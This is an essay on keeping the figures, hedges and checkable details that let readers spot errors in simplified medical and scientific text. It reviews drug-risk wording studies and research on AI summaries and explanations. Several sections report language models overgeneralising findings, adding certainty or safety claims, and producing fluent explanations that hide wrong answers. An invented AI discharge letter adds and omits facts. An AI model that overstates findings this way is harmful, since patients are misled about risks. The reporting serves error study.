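Leaving an exception out of tax guidance makes a rule sound broader than it is. Replacing a number with a word, or cutting a "may", can do the same to a medical or scientific claim. Readers can rarely catch the change from their own experience. A patient knows which knee the surgeon replaced, but not whether a drug harms 2 people in 100 or 20. The patient can only check one statement against another, so a simplified text has to keep the figures and limits that would contradict an exaggerated claim.

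### One risk in four wordings

Suppose that 2 in 100 people who take an invented arthritis pill have a stomach bleed within a year, compared with 1 in 100 similar people who don't take it. A writer could tell patients that stomach bleeds are "common", which is the official European label for a risk of this size. The writer could also say that the pill "doubles your risk", or that it causes a bleed in "one extra person in 100". A fourth option is a table with two rows:

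| | People who have a stomach bleed within a year |
|---|---|
| With the pill | 2 in 100 |
| Without the pill | 1 in 100 |

All four are accurate, but patients may judge the pill very differently depending on which one they read. "Common" might make them expect a bleed sooner or later. "Doubles your risk" sounds alarming, although 98 in 100 users have no bleed. "One extra person in 100" sounds small, but leaves out how many people bleed in total.

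Suppose a website makes three exaggerated claims about the pill. The next table shows whether a patient who knows only one of the wordings could reject each claim.

| Wording | "1 user in 10 has a bleed" | "The pill triples your risk" | "The pill causes bleeds in 2 users in 100" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Common" | No | No | No |
| "Doubles your risk" | No | Yes | No |
| "One extra person in 100" | No | No | Yes |
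| Two-row table | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A patient can use the two-row table to reject all three claims because they can derive the other figures from it. Two divided by one gives the doubling, and two minus one gives the extra person. The official definition of "common" excludes 1 in 10, but only a patient who knows the definition could use the word to reject that figure. These points rest on logic, and the main experiments on risk wording have measured readers' estimates, comprehension and choices, not how many exaggerated claims they reject.

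### What readers understand by "common"

In 1998 the European Commission recommended a set of verbal labels for how often a medicine's side effects occur. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (Berry and colleagues, 2002) reports four studies, with more than 750 people in total, in which readers of such labels grossly overestimated the risks. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviews ten randomized trials in which people read a short leaflet that gave the risk either as a label or as a number. Those who read the label gave much higher estimates of the risk than those who read the number.

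| Label | Official meaning | How much higher the average estimate was with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 11 points |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 points |

One of these trials involved 120 patients already taking statins, which lower cholesterol. The true risk of the "common" side effect, constipation, was 2.5%. According to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, patients who read "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, and those who read the number estimated it at 8.1%. For a "rare" side effect, the average estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%, although "rare" officially means less than 0.1%.

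The label "common" is vague, and it can also make an exaggerated risk look right. A patient who thinks it means about a third has no reason to doubt a website that claims a third of statin users get constipated, and might wrongly dispute a doctor who gives the correct figure.

Büchter and colleagues found that even among readers who had the number, only 9% to 50% gave the correct probability, perhaps because some thought their own risk was above average. Adding the number to the label, as European guidelines now recommend, may not be enough either, because in one trial the label seemed to weaken the number's effect on how likely readers thought the side effect was. The evidence is also limited, since most participants only imagined taking the drug and two British research groups ran all ten trials.

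### Relative risks and the missing starting point

In 1995, British media reports and letters to doctors warned that certain contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was only 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra case per 7,000 women. Büchter and colleagues recount that many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The 100% figure was accurate, but women could not tell from it how small the original risk was.

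Relative figures can exaggerate benefits too. An advertisement for the statin Lipitor claimed that it "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, point out that the risk over four years was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it. In a randomized trial, *The effect of alternative summary statistics for communicating risk reduction* (2009), people were more likely to accept statins after reading the relative reduction than after reading absolute figures.

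Schwartz and Woloshin's sentence about Lipitor mistakenly gives the stroke risk as "2.8% with Lipitor" and "1.5% without Lipitor", which would mean that the drug nearly doubles the risk. Readers can see that the two figures are swapped, because the advertisement and the rest of the passage describe a reduction. If a simplifier had kept only the difference of 1.3 percentage points, readers could not have spotted the swap.

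### Showing what happens without the drug

Standard European drug leaflets list how often people who take a drug have a symptom, but not how often other people have it. This matters because many listed "side effects" are ordinary complaints. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* (Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues, 2018) cites research which found that beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, did not cause 28 of the 33 side effects listed for patients with heart failure.

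Mühlbauer and colleagues gave 397 lay people one of four leaflets for an invented drug, Suffia. The standard leaflet used labels and ranges, and the other three gave figures for how often symptoms occurred with and without the drug. For instance, 5 in 100 people had a slow heartbeat with Suffia and 2 in 100 without it, while anaemia affected 4 in 100 either way. Participants said how many cases of each symptom Suffia caused.

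For the two symptoms that were more frequent with the drug Suffia, 1.9% to 2.8% of readers of the standard leaflet answered correctly, compared with 55.0% to 81.9% of readers of the other leaflets. For anaemia, 1.9% of readers of the standard leaflet correctly answered that the drug caused no cases, compared with 23.8% to 70.5% of readers of the other leaflets.

The gap is so wide partly because the standard leaflet did not contain the answer, whereas the others stated it in a sentence and gave the figures. The result still shows what readers assume when the comparison is missing. When a leaflet lists anaemia as a "common" side effect of Suffia, readers blame the drug for cases it didn't cause and have no way to discover the mistake. They can see it when the leaflet includes a row with the figures for people not taking the drug.

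### The drug facts box

Schwartz and Woloshin, working with H. Gilbert Welch, developed the drug facts box, a one-page summary with a table that compares outcomes with and without a drug. They took the data from reviews published by the FDA, which typically run to hundreds of pages. The box is much simpler than the reviews but keeps the figures for benefits and side effects.

In 2009 the three researchers published two randomized trials of the box. In the first, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which clearly worked better. The advertisements used real data with made-up drug names. One group of 109 also saw drug facts boxes, while the other 122 saw the usual small print on risks and side effects. Of those who saw the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, reports that 70%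 of those who saw the boxes, but only 8% of the others, recognized that the better drug was "a lot more effective".

The other trial used a statin and a blood thinner. With the boxes, 72% of participants correctly identified how much the statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% without them. Among those without boxes, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These trials come closer to testing error detection than a quiz does, because choosing the better heartburn drug meant discounting the advertisement for the other one. However, the usual small print contained no benefit data, so the trials compared having those figures with not having them, rather than an easy table with a difficult one. Schwartz and Woloshin also declared a financial interest as co-founders and shareholders of the company Informulary.

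### The objection that readers can't handle numbers

When Schwartz and Woloshin first proposed the box, the FDA worried that consumers might not understand the data. The low share of correct estimates in Büchter and colleagues' review supports this concern. So does the Suffia experiment, where many people gave wrong answers even though the correct one was on the page.

Most people can find a figure in a clear table. In one of Schwartz and Woloshin's studies, 97% of 203 participants correctly read percentages from the benefit section of a drug information box. In another, 274 people given a full box, with nine rows of data about a breast cancer drug, answered four out of five questions correctly on average. Dartmouth Medical School's *Inside the Box* (2007) presented such findings as evidence against the belief that numbers are too hard for the public.

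These scores measure comprehension, not error detection. But the objection would justify replacing numbers with words only if words worked better for people who struggle with numbers, and the trials of risk labels suggest that words usually give readers a less accurate idea of the risk.

The evidence is less clear on how to write the numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* suggests that some readers are more accurate with frequencies such as "2 in 100" than with percentages. In a trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages combined with frequencies, and sometimes better. Either format is probably fine if the writer uses it consistently. "1 in 50 with the pill and 1 in 100 without" is correct, but the denominators differ, so some readers may think that 1 in 100 is the bigger risk.

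### AI summaries that widen a finding

A summary can also overstate a finding without changing its figures. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how often AI summaries widen the scope of scientific conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and full articles, and looked for three changes: turning a result about particular people into a general statement, such as "statins reduce heart attacks"; moving a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a description into a recommendation.

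According to one abstract, the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. That description left out the 26-week period and added a safety claim absent from the original conclusion.

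Given a simple request to summarize a medical abstract, the newer models in the study added a broader claim in 14% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 71% (LLaMA 3.3 70B) of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by human experts. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad claim. However, the human experts were writing for other experts, and journalists or press officers might have done worse.

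Asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies backfired and roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. DeepSeek's rate of broad claims rose from 29% to 67% and ChatGPT-4o's from 48% to 61%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%.

Some of the changes matter much more than others. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which few patients would notice or need to notice. They also did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Just over half of the 200 abstracts already contained at least one broad claim, and if any of those claims went beyond the evidence, a faithful summary would have repeated the error.

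### Tests of newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether newer models keep a text's degree of certainty when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, but a model paraphrased this as the cause. A second model compared each rewrite with its original and judged which sounded more certain.

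The table shows the results for the largest models they tested from three companies.

| Model | Scientific finding rewritten as news: certainty changed | Of all rewrites, more certain | Radiology sentence paraphrased: certainty changed | Of all rewrites, more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

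Models newer than those of 2025 therefore still have the problem, though its direction varies. When GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of a scientific finding, it usually made the finding sound less certain.

Belem and colleagues asked five smaller models to rewrite radiology sentences for a patient without medical training, and the models changed the certainty of 12.5% to 26.8% of them. Four of the five changed certainty less often when simplifying than when paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five in succession.

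Explicit instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the smaller models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and the remaining changes no longer tended to increase certainty. A specific instruction may work better than a general request for accuracy, but the two studies used different models and measures. Human judges often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so all these percentages are approximate.

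### Hedges that give readers something to use

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate research conclusions. Lay people interpreted unqualified general statements more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. On average, participants interpreted a conclusion more narrowly if it was in the past tense or contained a hedge.

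Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a typical positive result. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the flat "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the flat version 52% of the time, sometimes on the grounds that lay readers would find it easier. Many people disliked "XYZ might be an effective treatment", and one objected that a person "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

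The objection is good, because hardly any result could contradict "might". General hedges are also so common that readers learn little from them about a particular finding. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found them in nearly all articles in most of the fields it examined.

A hedge is more useful when it gives the reason for doubt. In another trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin added short explanations of two uncertainties to information about drugs. The first was whether a drug that improves a test result, such as cholesterol, also improves patients' health. With this explanation, 71% of people chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one known only to lower cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. The second was the safety of new drugs. Explaining it raised the share who chose an equally effective older drug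 from 34% to 53%.

### Which figures and hedges to keep

Before cutting a figure or a hedge, a writer can list the ways people are most likely to exaggerate the claim. If the original contradicts one of these exaggerations and the simplified version doesn't, the figure or hedge has to stay.

A plain explanation of a drug's risks and benefits usually needs to keep the numbers with and without the drug, out of the same total and over a stated period. The writer can drop decimals unless the comparison depends on them. For example, rounding 1.4 and 0.6 in 100 to whole numbers would make the two risks look equal. If the trial was too small to show whether the drug caused the difference, the writer should say so alongside the figures: "2 in 100 with the pill and 1 in 100 without, a difference that could be due to chance."

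A writer simplifying a research finding should normally keep who took part, what the researchers compared and how long they followed people. A plain version of the dulaglutide result might be: "Over 26 weeks, young people with type 2 diabetes controlled their blood sugar better with dulaglutide than with a dummy drug. The drug did not change their body mass index." A parent who reads this can reject an advertisement that promises weight loss and ask a doctor what happens after 26 weeks. This version leaves out the original's detail that only some participants were taking other diabetes medicines. Most readers could do without that detail, but a parent whose child already takes one of those medicines may need it.

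## Giving the reader something to check against

Besides keeping the details that contradict an exaggeration, a writer can add new information, such as a second way of working out the answer or a note from a fact-checker.

Take a question from an experiment by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. A bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile is six inches square. What is its area in square feet? An invented wrong solution might read:

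> The floor has 10 × 20 = 200 tiles. Each tile is half a foot long and half a foot wide, so it covers half a square foot. The area is 100 square feet.

The sentences are short and plain, but a tile of that size covers only a quarter of a square foot. Even plainer words would not make the slip easier to see. A second solution might:

> The floor is 10 × 6 = 60 inches wide, which is 5 feet. It is 20 × 6 = 120 inches long, which is 10 feet. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

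Anyone who reads both knows that at least one of them is wrong, even without spotting the mistake about the tile.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

A reader who gets an answer from an AI system can accept it, solve the problem alone, or check the answer, perhaps using an explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of these options. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. If checking the explanation takes about as long as solving the problem, many people won't bother.

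Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, and each wrong answer sets the reader back the equivalent of ten minutes. A reader who accepts every answer unchecked then loses an average of two minutes per answer. A reliable one-minute check is worthwhile, but a nine-minute check isn't, even if solving the problem would take an hour. Checking therefore has to take less time than the reader would lose on average by accepting the answer unchecked, as well as less time than solving the problem.

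Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation, and fewer still when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for right ones. These results suggest that simplifying an explanation can help readers catch errors if the explanation contains something they can check.

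Many explanations give the reader nothing to check the answer against. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the line, the person would have to solve the maze. If the line does cross a wall, the person knows that this route fails, but not whether another one works.

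By contrast, an AI might explain why it called a product review positive by highlighting the words that influenced it most. The highlights describe how the AI reached its verdict but give the reader no separate way to check whether the verdict is right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let readers verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations produced the same benefit. Because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

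### Explanations that did not help people reject wrong advice

Two experiments from 2026 tested explanations that offered readers little new to check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw photographs, specifications and an AI's verdict for 16 cars. According to three car experts, the verdict was right for three quarters of the cars.

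People rejected 40.0% of the AI's wrong verdicts without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they followed 74.6% of the right verdicts with explanations, up from 69.9% without. Overall accuracy improved because the AI was usually right and people agreed with it more often.

The explanations relied on the car's condition and specifications, which people could already see. They didn't include information such as the prices of similar cars, which would have given buyers an independent standard. This fits Fok and Weld's argument.

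Some participants also saw one AI verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications. When these two agreed, showing them made people more likely to follow right advice (80.0% against 70.8%) but less likely to reject wrong advice (25.0% against 37.5%). When they disagreed, showing them made no difference. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen cars for which the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not independent.

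In the other experiment, reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight public claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could check a verdict by opening the two documents the AI had based it on, and could either use the verdict or call for more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty.

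| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. The percentages give a d′ between 0.98 and 1.03 in every group, so the three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The explanations did lead fewer people to open all the documents. This saves time when an explanation reports the documents faithfully, but people could miss an error when it doesn't.

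The experiment also suggests that people are more likely to check when checking is easy. The documents opened on the same screen, and only three of the 208 people never looked at one. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, which used links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Because everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, it can't show how much they improved error detection.

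Neither experiment varied how much effort checking took, so both results fit the argument but don't test it directly. A better test would be to give some buyers recent sale prices of similar cars and others a general explanation, then compare how many wrong verdicts each group rejected.

### A score for explanations that reveal errors

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure whether an explanation helps a reader judge an answer. A rater first sees a question and an answer without an explanation, and decides whether the answer is right. The answers are then sorted into four groups by whether they are right and whether the rater accepted them. For each group, the researchers calculate how often a rater who sees the explanation gives the correct verdict. The balanced verifiability score, v_bal, is the average of these four rates.

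The following invented example has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with the explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

v_bal = (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.64

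With the explanation, the rater's accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, but the number of wrong answers caught falls from ten to eight. The low score makes this problem visible. A rater who accepted everything would be right 80% of the time but score only 0.5. A rater whose verdicts never changed would also score 0.5, getting everything right in two groups and everything wrong in the others.

The drawback of giving the groups equal weight is that a handful of wrong answers determines half the score of a model that makes few mistakes. One model in the study answered 98% of 200 competition problems correctly, which left about four wrong answers to divide between two groups.

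### The student study and the AI raters

Zhu and colleagues first tried the task on 19 university students, who judged answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the explanation. The explanations gave these students no obvious advantage, but the difference was only about four judgments out of roughly 145 in each condition, which is too small to show that explanations hurt.

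The students were not typical weaker readers. They had passed a maths test to enter the study, and their results without explanations suggest that they could work out many of the answers themselves. A reader who could not might gain more from an explanation or be more easily misled.

For everything else, Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models as raters. Without an explanation or time to reason, these models were right 55.0% of the time, but with an explanation they were right 84.8% of the time. When allowed to reason first, they were right 85.0% of the time without an explanation, so the explanation had mostly replaced reasoning they could do themselves.

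The AI raters agreed with the students only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement) in the two conditions chosen for the main experiments. In those conditions, the raters reasoned before judging an answer alone but not before judging one with an explanation, so some verdicts may have become worse because the rater had less chance to think. The raters' verdicts are useful for comparing explanations under the same conditions, but they do not measure how many errors people would catch.

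### Better models, but not better explanations

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu and OLMo, through several stages of training. Both became far more accurate, with Tulu going from 32% to 88% on grade-school maths. The verifiability scores also rose overall, but nearly all of the gain came from raters accepting more right answers. The scores stayed almost flat after the first stage, in which the models learn to imitate example answers. From then to the finished model, the change ranged from −0.018 to +0.046 across four sets of questions.

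The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to produce the kind of answer raters prefer. It lowered the score for both models on grade-school maths, from 0.854 to 0.823 for Tulu and from 0.799 to 0.782 for OLMo, and raised it slightly on the other sets.

The change is more consistent in the detailed figures. In all eight comparisons, raters accepted more of the right answers after preference optimization but caught fewer of the wrong ones, if both groups of wrong answers count equally. They seem to have become more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent explanations made the wrong answers more convincing. Another possible reason is that training removed the obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones were harder to catch.

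Stronger models often had lower scores than weaker ones. On grade-school maths, DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time, but its score was only 0.569 because raters who saw its explanations missed most of its mistakes. However, one of the larger models had the highest score on competition problems.

### Rewording an explanation or adding to it

Zhu and colleagues also had a small model rewrite explanations without changing the answers. The "simplified" version cut filler and repetition but was supposed to keep every step and number. Of the other two versions, one used numbered steps and the other used a more formal style.

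Two further methods added information. In the first, the rewriting model compared the explanation with other solutions to the same problem and pointed out likely errors. In the second, a stronger model checked each factual claim, and the rewriting model inserted a visible note wherever the stronger model found a mistake or could not verify a claim.

The table shows the range of changes in the score for explanations from three models.

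| Rewrite | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Academic subjects | Questions that often draw false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Formal style | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
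| Comparison with other solutions | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Notes from a fact-checker | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Simplifying the explanations lowered the score on grade-school maths for all three models. Nearly all of the loss arose because the simplified explanations corrected fewer of the misjudgments that raters made without an explanation. Corrections fell for both right and wrong answers, so the raters had not merely become more willing to accept answers.

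One possible cause is the loss of repetition, since the rewriter was told to remove restatements of the question and repeated values. If a solution uses 12 where the question gave 21, restating the question puts the two numbers closer together. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the small rewriting model may also have dropped steps it was told to keep.

Comparing with other solutions helped on both kinds of maths. Different calculations can expose a mistake, as in the bathroom floor example. But it worked badly on questions that often get false answers. For Tulu's explanations, the share of previously missed errors that raters caught fell from 42% to about 20%. Other solutions may repeat the same false belief, which makes the mistake look more credible. The used-car buyers had a similar problem when two verdicts from one model agreed.

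Notes from a fact-checker improved the score on both sets of factual questions. But these notes nearly give the rater the verdict, so the gain depends on how good the checker is and how much the rater trusts it. The method is also harder to use on answers from the strongest available model, because no stronger model can check them.

Zhu and colleagues found that making the least confident explanations sound uncertain helped little, usually raising the score by less than 0.02. Hedging every explanation worked about as well. The models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

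### Layouts that make steps easier to check

Zhou and colleagues found a clear benefit from presenting explanations interactively. They gave each of 125 students ten solutions to grade-school maths problems and asked whether each solution was right and, if not, where it went wrong. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive pages that broke the solution into text segments, lines of simple code or a diagram.

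| Format | Correct verdicts | Correct location of the error | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time could be due to chance.

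The share of correct verdicts is misleading because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average with any format. The interactive pages might therefore have made students more suspicious instead of better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The students' success at locating errors is stronger evidence that the pages helped, since the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually be wrong.

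The problems came from the same collection that Zhu and colleagues used for grade-school maths, so a difference in subject does not explain why a new format helped in one study and not in the other. The interactive pages put the question next to the solution, listed the question's key numbers, and used matching colours to show where each number appeared. In the bathroom problem, a student could look from "half a square foot" to the tile's measurements without searching for them. The simplified text in the other study made numbers harder to trace because it removed repeated values.

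The readers differed too. A person may lose track of a number in a long paragraph, while an AI rater receives the whole text at once and can't click through coloured steps. Zhou and colleagues also used solutions with planted errors, whereas Zhu and colleagues used mistakes that models had made on their own. No study has varied these factors separately, so it is unclear whether the layout, the summary of the question or the kind of reader mattered most.

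Readers need more than colours and buttons to check longer reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonDiag, a tool that flags possible errors in an AI's reasoning and draws lines from each one to the later steps that depend on it. It checks factual claims against web pages and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from earlier steps. In one case, a mathematics student traced a wrong answer back through a 97-step calculation and found that the AI had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

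The tool flagged about 80% of the faulty sentences in 13 reasoning records, but only about 30% of its flags marked a real error, so it narrows the search but leaves the user with many false alarms to check. The 16 people who tried it rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues describe no comparison group that worked without the tool, so the ratings show that users liked it, but not that it helped them catch more mistakes.

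### What patients can check for themselves

Patients can easily check some details in their medical notes, such as which knee the surgeon replaced, because they already know the answer. In Bell and colleagues' survey of 22,889 patients who had read their visit notes, 21.1% reported a mistake, and 42.3% of those patients considered it serious. This is good evidence that access to notes can help reveal possible errors, including some that matter.

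In the survey, 21 in 100 patients reported a mistake in their notes, but this can't be treated as a detection rate because nobody knows how many patients' notes contained mistakes. If 25 in 100 did, most of those affected noticed, but if 80 in 100 did, most missed the mistakes or stayed silent. The survey also counted anything patients believed to be a mistake, and some may have misread a note or disagreed with a correct one. Calculating a detection rate would require an independent check of the notes, including those from patients who reported nothing.

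Patients can check an explanation more easily if the writer asks them about specific facts, such as "We replaced your left knee. We also recorded that you are allergic to penicillin. Are both of these correct?" They can compare these two facts with what they already know, whereas "Please tell us if anything is wrong" leaves them to work out what to look for.

When patients don't know a fact, the writer has to give them something to check it against. A letter about a new painkiller could print the usual adult dose next to the prescribed one, so that a tenfold error would stand out. The usual dose should come from the medicine's official leaflet, not from the hospital note, which may be the source of the error.

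## Comparing the simplified text with its source: evidence from medical records

A patient can question a wrong dose in a letter, but not a scan result that the letter leaves out. To find omissions, somebody has to go through the original hospital note and check whether each point appears in the letter. They also have to check each statement in the letter against the note to find anything the simplifier added or changed.

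### A two-way audit of a discharge letter

Suppose a woman goes home after a week in hospital with pneumonia. Her discharge note, which is invented, reads:

> Pneumonia, right lung. IV antibiotics, then doxycycline once daily for 5 more days. Chest CT: incidental 8 mm nodule; repeat CT in 3 months. Ramipril 10 mg stopped because of low BP; not to restart before GP review in 1 week.

An AI model turns the note into a plain letter:

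> You had pneumonia, which is a lung infection. We gave you antibiotics through a drip, and the infection has now cleared. Take doxycycline twice a day for 5 more days. We stopped your ramipril 10 mg because your blood pressure was low. See your GP in 1 week.

The audit has five steps:

1. Split both texts into single claims, each of which could be right or wrong by itself. "Take doxycycline twice a day for 5 more days" contains three, about the drug, how often to take it and for how long. Counted this way, the note has 12 claims and the letter has 10.
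2. Check each claim in the letter against the note. Seven match. The explanation that pneumonia is a lung infection is not in the note, but any medical reference will confirm it. "The infection has now cleared" is an addition with no support, and "twice a day" is a distortion of "once daily".
3. Check each claim in the note against the letter. Seven survive and one is distorted. The other four are missing: the side of the pneumonia, the nodule, the repeat scan and the instruction not to restart ramipril, a blood pressure drug, before seeing the GP.
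4. Grade the harm that each error could do.
5. Decide who must approve the letter before the patient gets it.

An auditor who stopped after the second step would find eight correct claims out of ten and miss the most dangerous error. A lung nodule is usually harmless but can be an early cancer, and the woman doesn't know she needs another scan.

| Error | Kind | What might happen | Possible harm |
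|---|---|---|---|
| "The infection has now cleared" | Addition | She stops the antibiotic early and the pneumonia returns. | Moderate |
| "Twice a day" | Distortion | She takes double the dose and runs out of tablets halfway. | Mild |
| No nodule and no repeat scan | Two omissions | A cancer grows for months before anyone looks. | Severe |
| No warning about ramipril | Omission | She restarts it too soon and faints. | Moderate |
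| No mention of the right lung | Omission | Probably nothing. | None |

Researchers define these categories differently. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) counts a missing fact as an omission only if patients need it for safe and effective care, so the missing "right" would not count. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (2026) uses only two grades. An error is critical if it could harm the patient, for example by naming the wrong kind of liver cancer, and a formal inaccuracy if it changes neither the meaning of the disease nor its treatment.

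### What the auditor and the patient can each see

The note also contains an inherited error. The woman has always taken 5 mg of ramipril, but a doctor typed 10 mg. The letter repeats the figure, so the auditor marks it as a match. An experienced auditor might question an impossible dose, but 10 mg is an ordinary one. The woman can find the mistake by comparing the letter with her medicine box.

She is much less able to find the errors that the AI model introduced. She might catch "twice a day" by checking the pharmacy's label, but she has nothing at home that mentions the nodule. The auditor can find it in seconds because it is in the note.

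The expert reviews of AI simplification also counted only the errors that simplification introduced, because the reviewers used the original record as the standard. Their error rates leave out errors already in the record. These may not be rare, since many patients in Bell and colleagues' survey reported mistakes in their notes.

### What experts found

Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries from a New York hospital group in the summer of 2023. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the reading level from grade 11 to grade 6. Resident physicians then compared the plain versions with the originals, with two independently reviewing each summary, for a total of 100 reviews.

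In 54 reviews, the physician rated the plain version completely correct. In the other 46, the physician found some inaccuracy, and in 18 of those, a possible safety risk. Omissions were the most common problem, with 24 cases. Only four were hallucinations, statements that the original did not support. In one, the plain summary gave chest pain as the reason for admission, although it did not appear in the account of the hospital stay.

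Another summary mentioned "water pills for heart problems". The patient had only resumed their usual home medicines, but the physician thought the phrase could suggest a new episode of heart failure. A claim can match the record and still mislead, so an auditor also has to consider what the patient is likely to conclude from it.

Zaretsky and colleagues worried less about omissions than about hallucinations, because patients can also open the original summary. But the original is little help to a patient who needed a plain version, because they would have to search 1,500 words of medical language for a fact without knowing it was missing from the simplified one.

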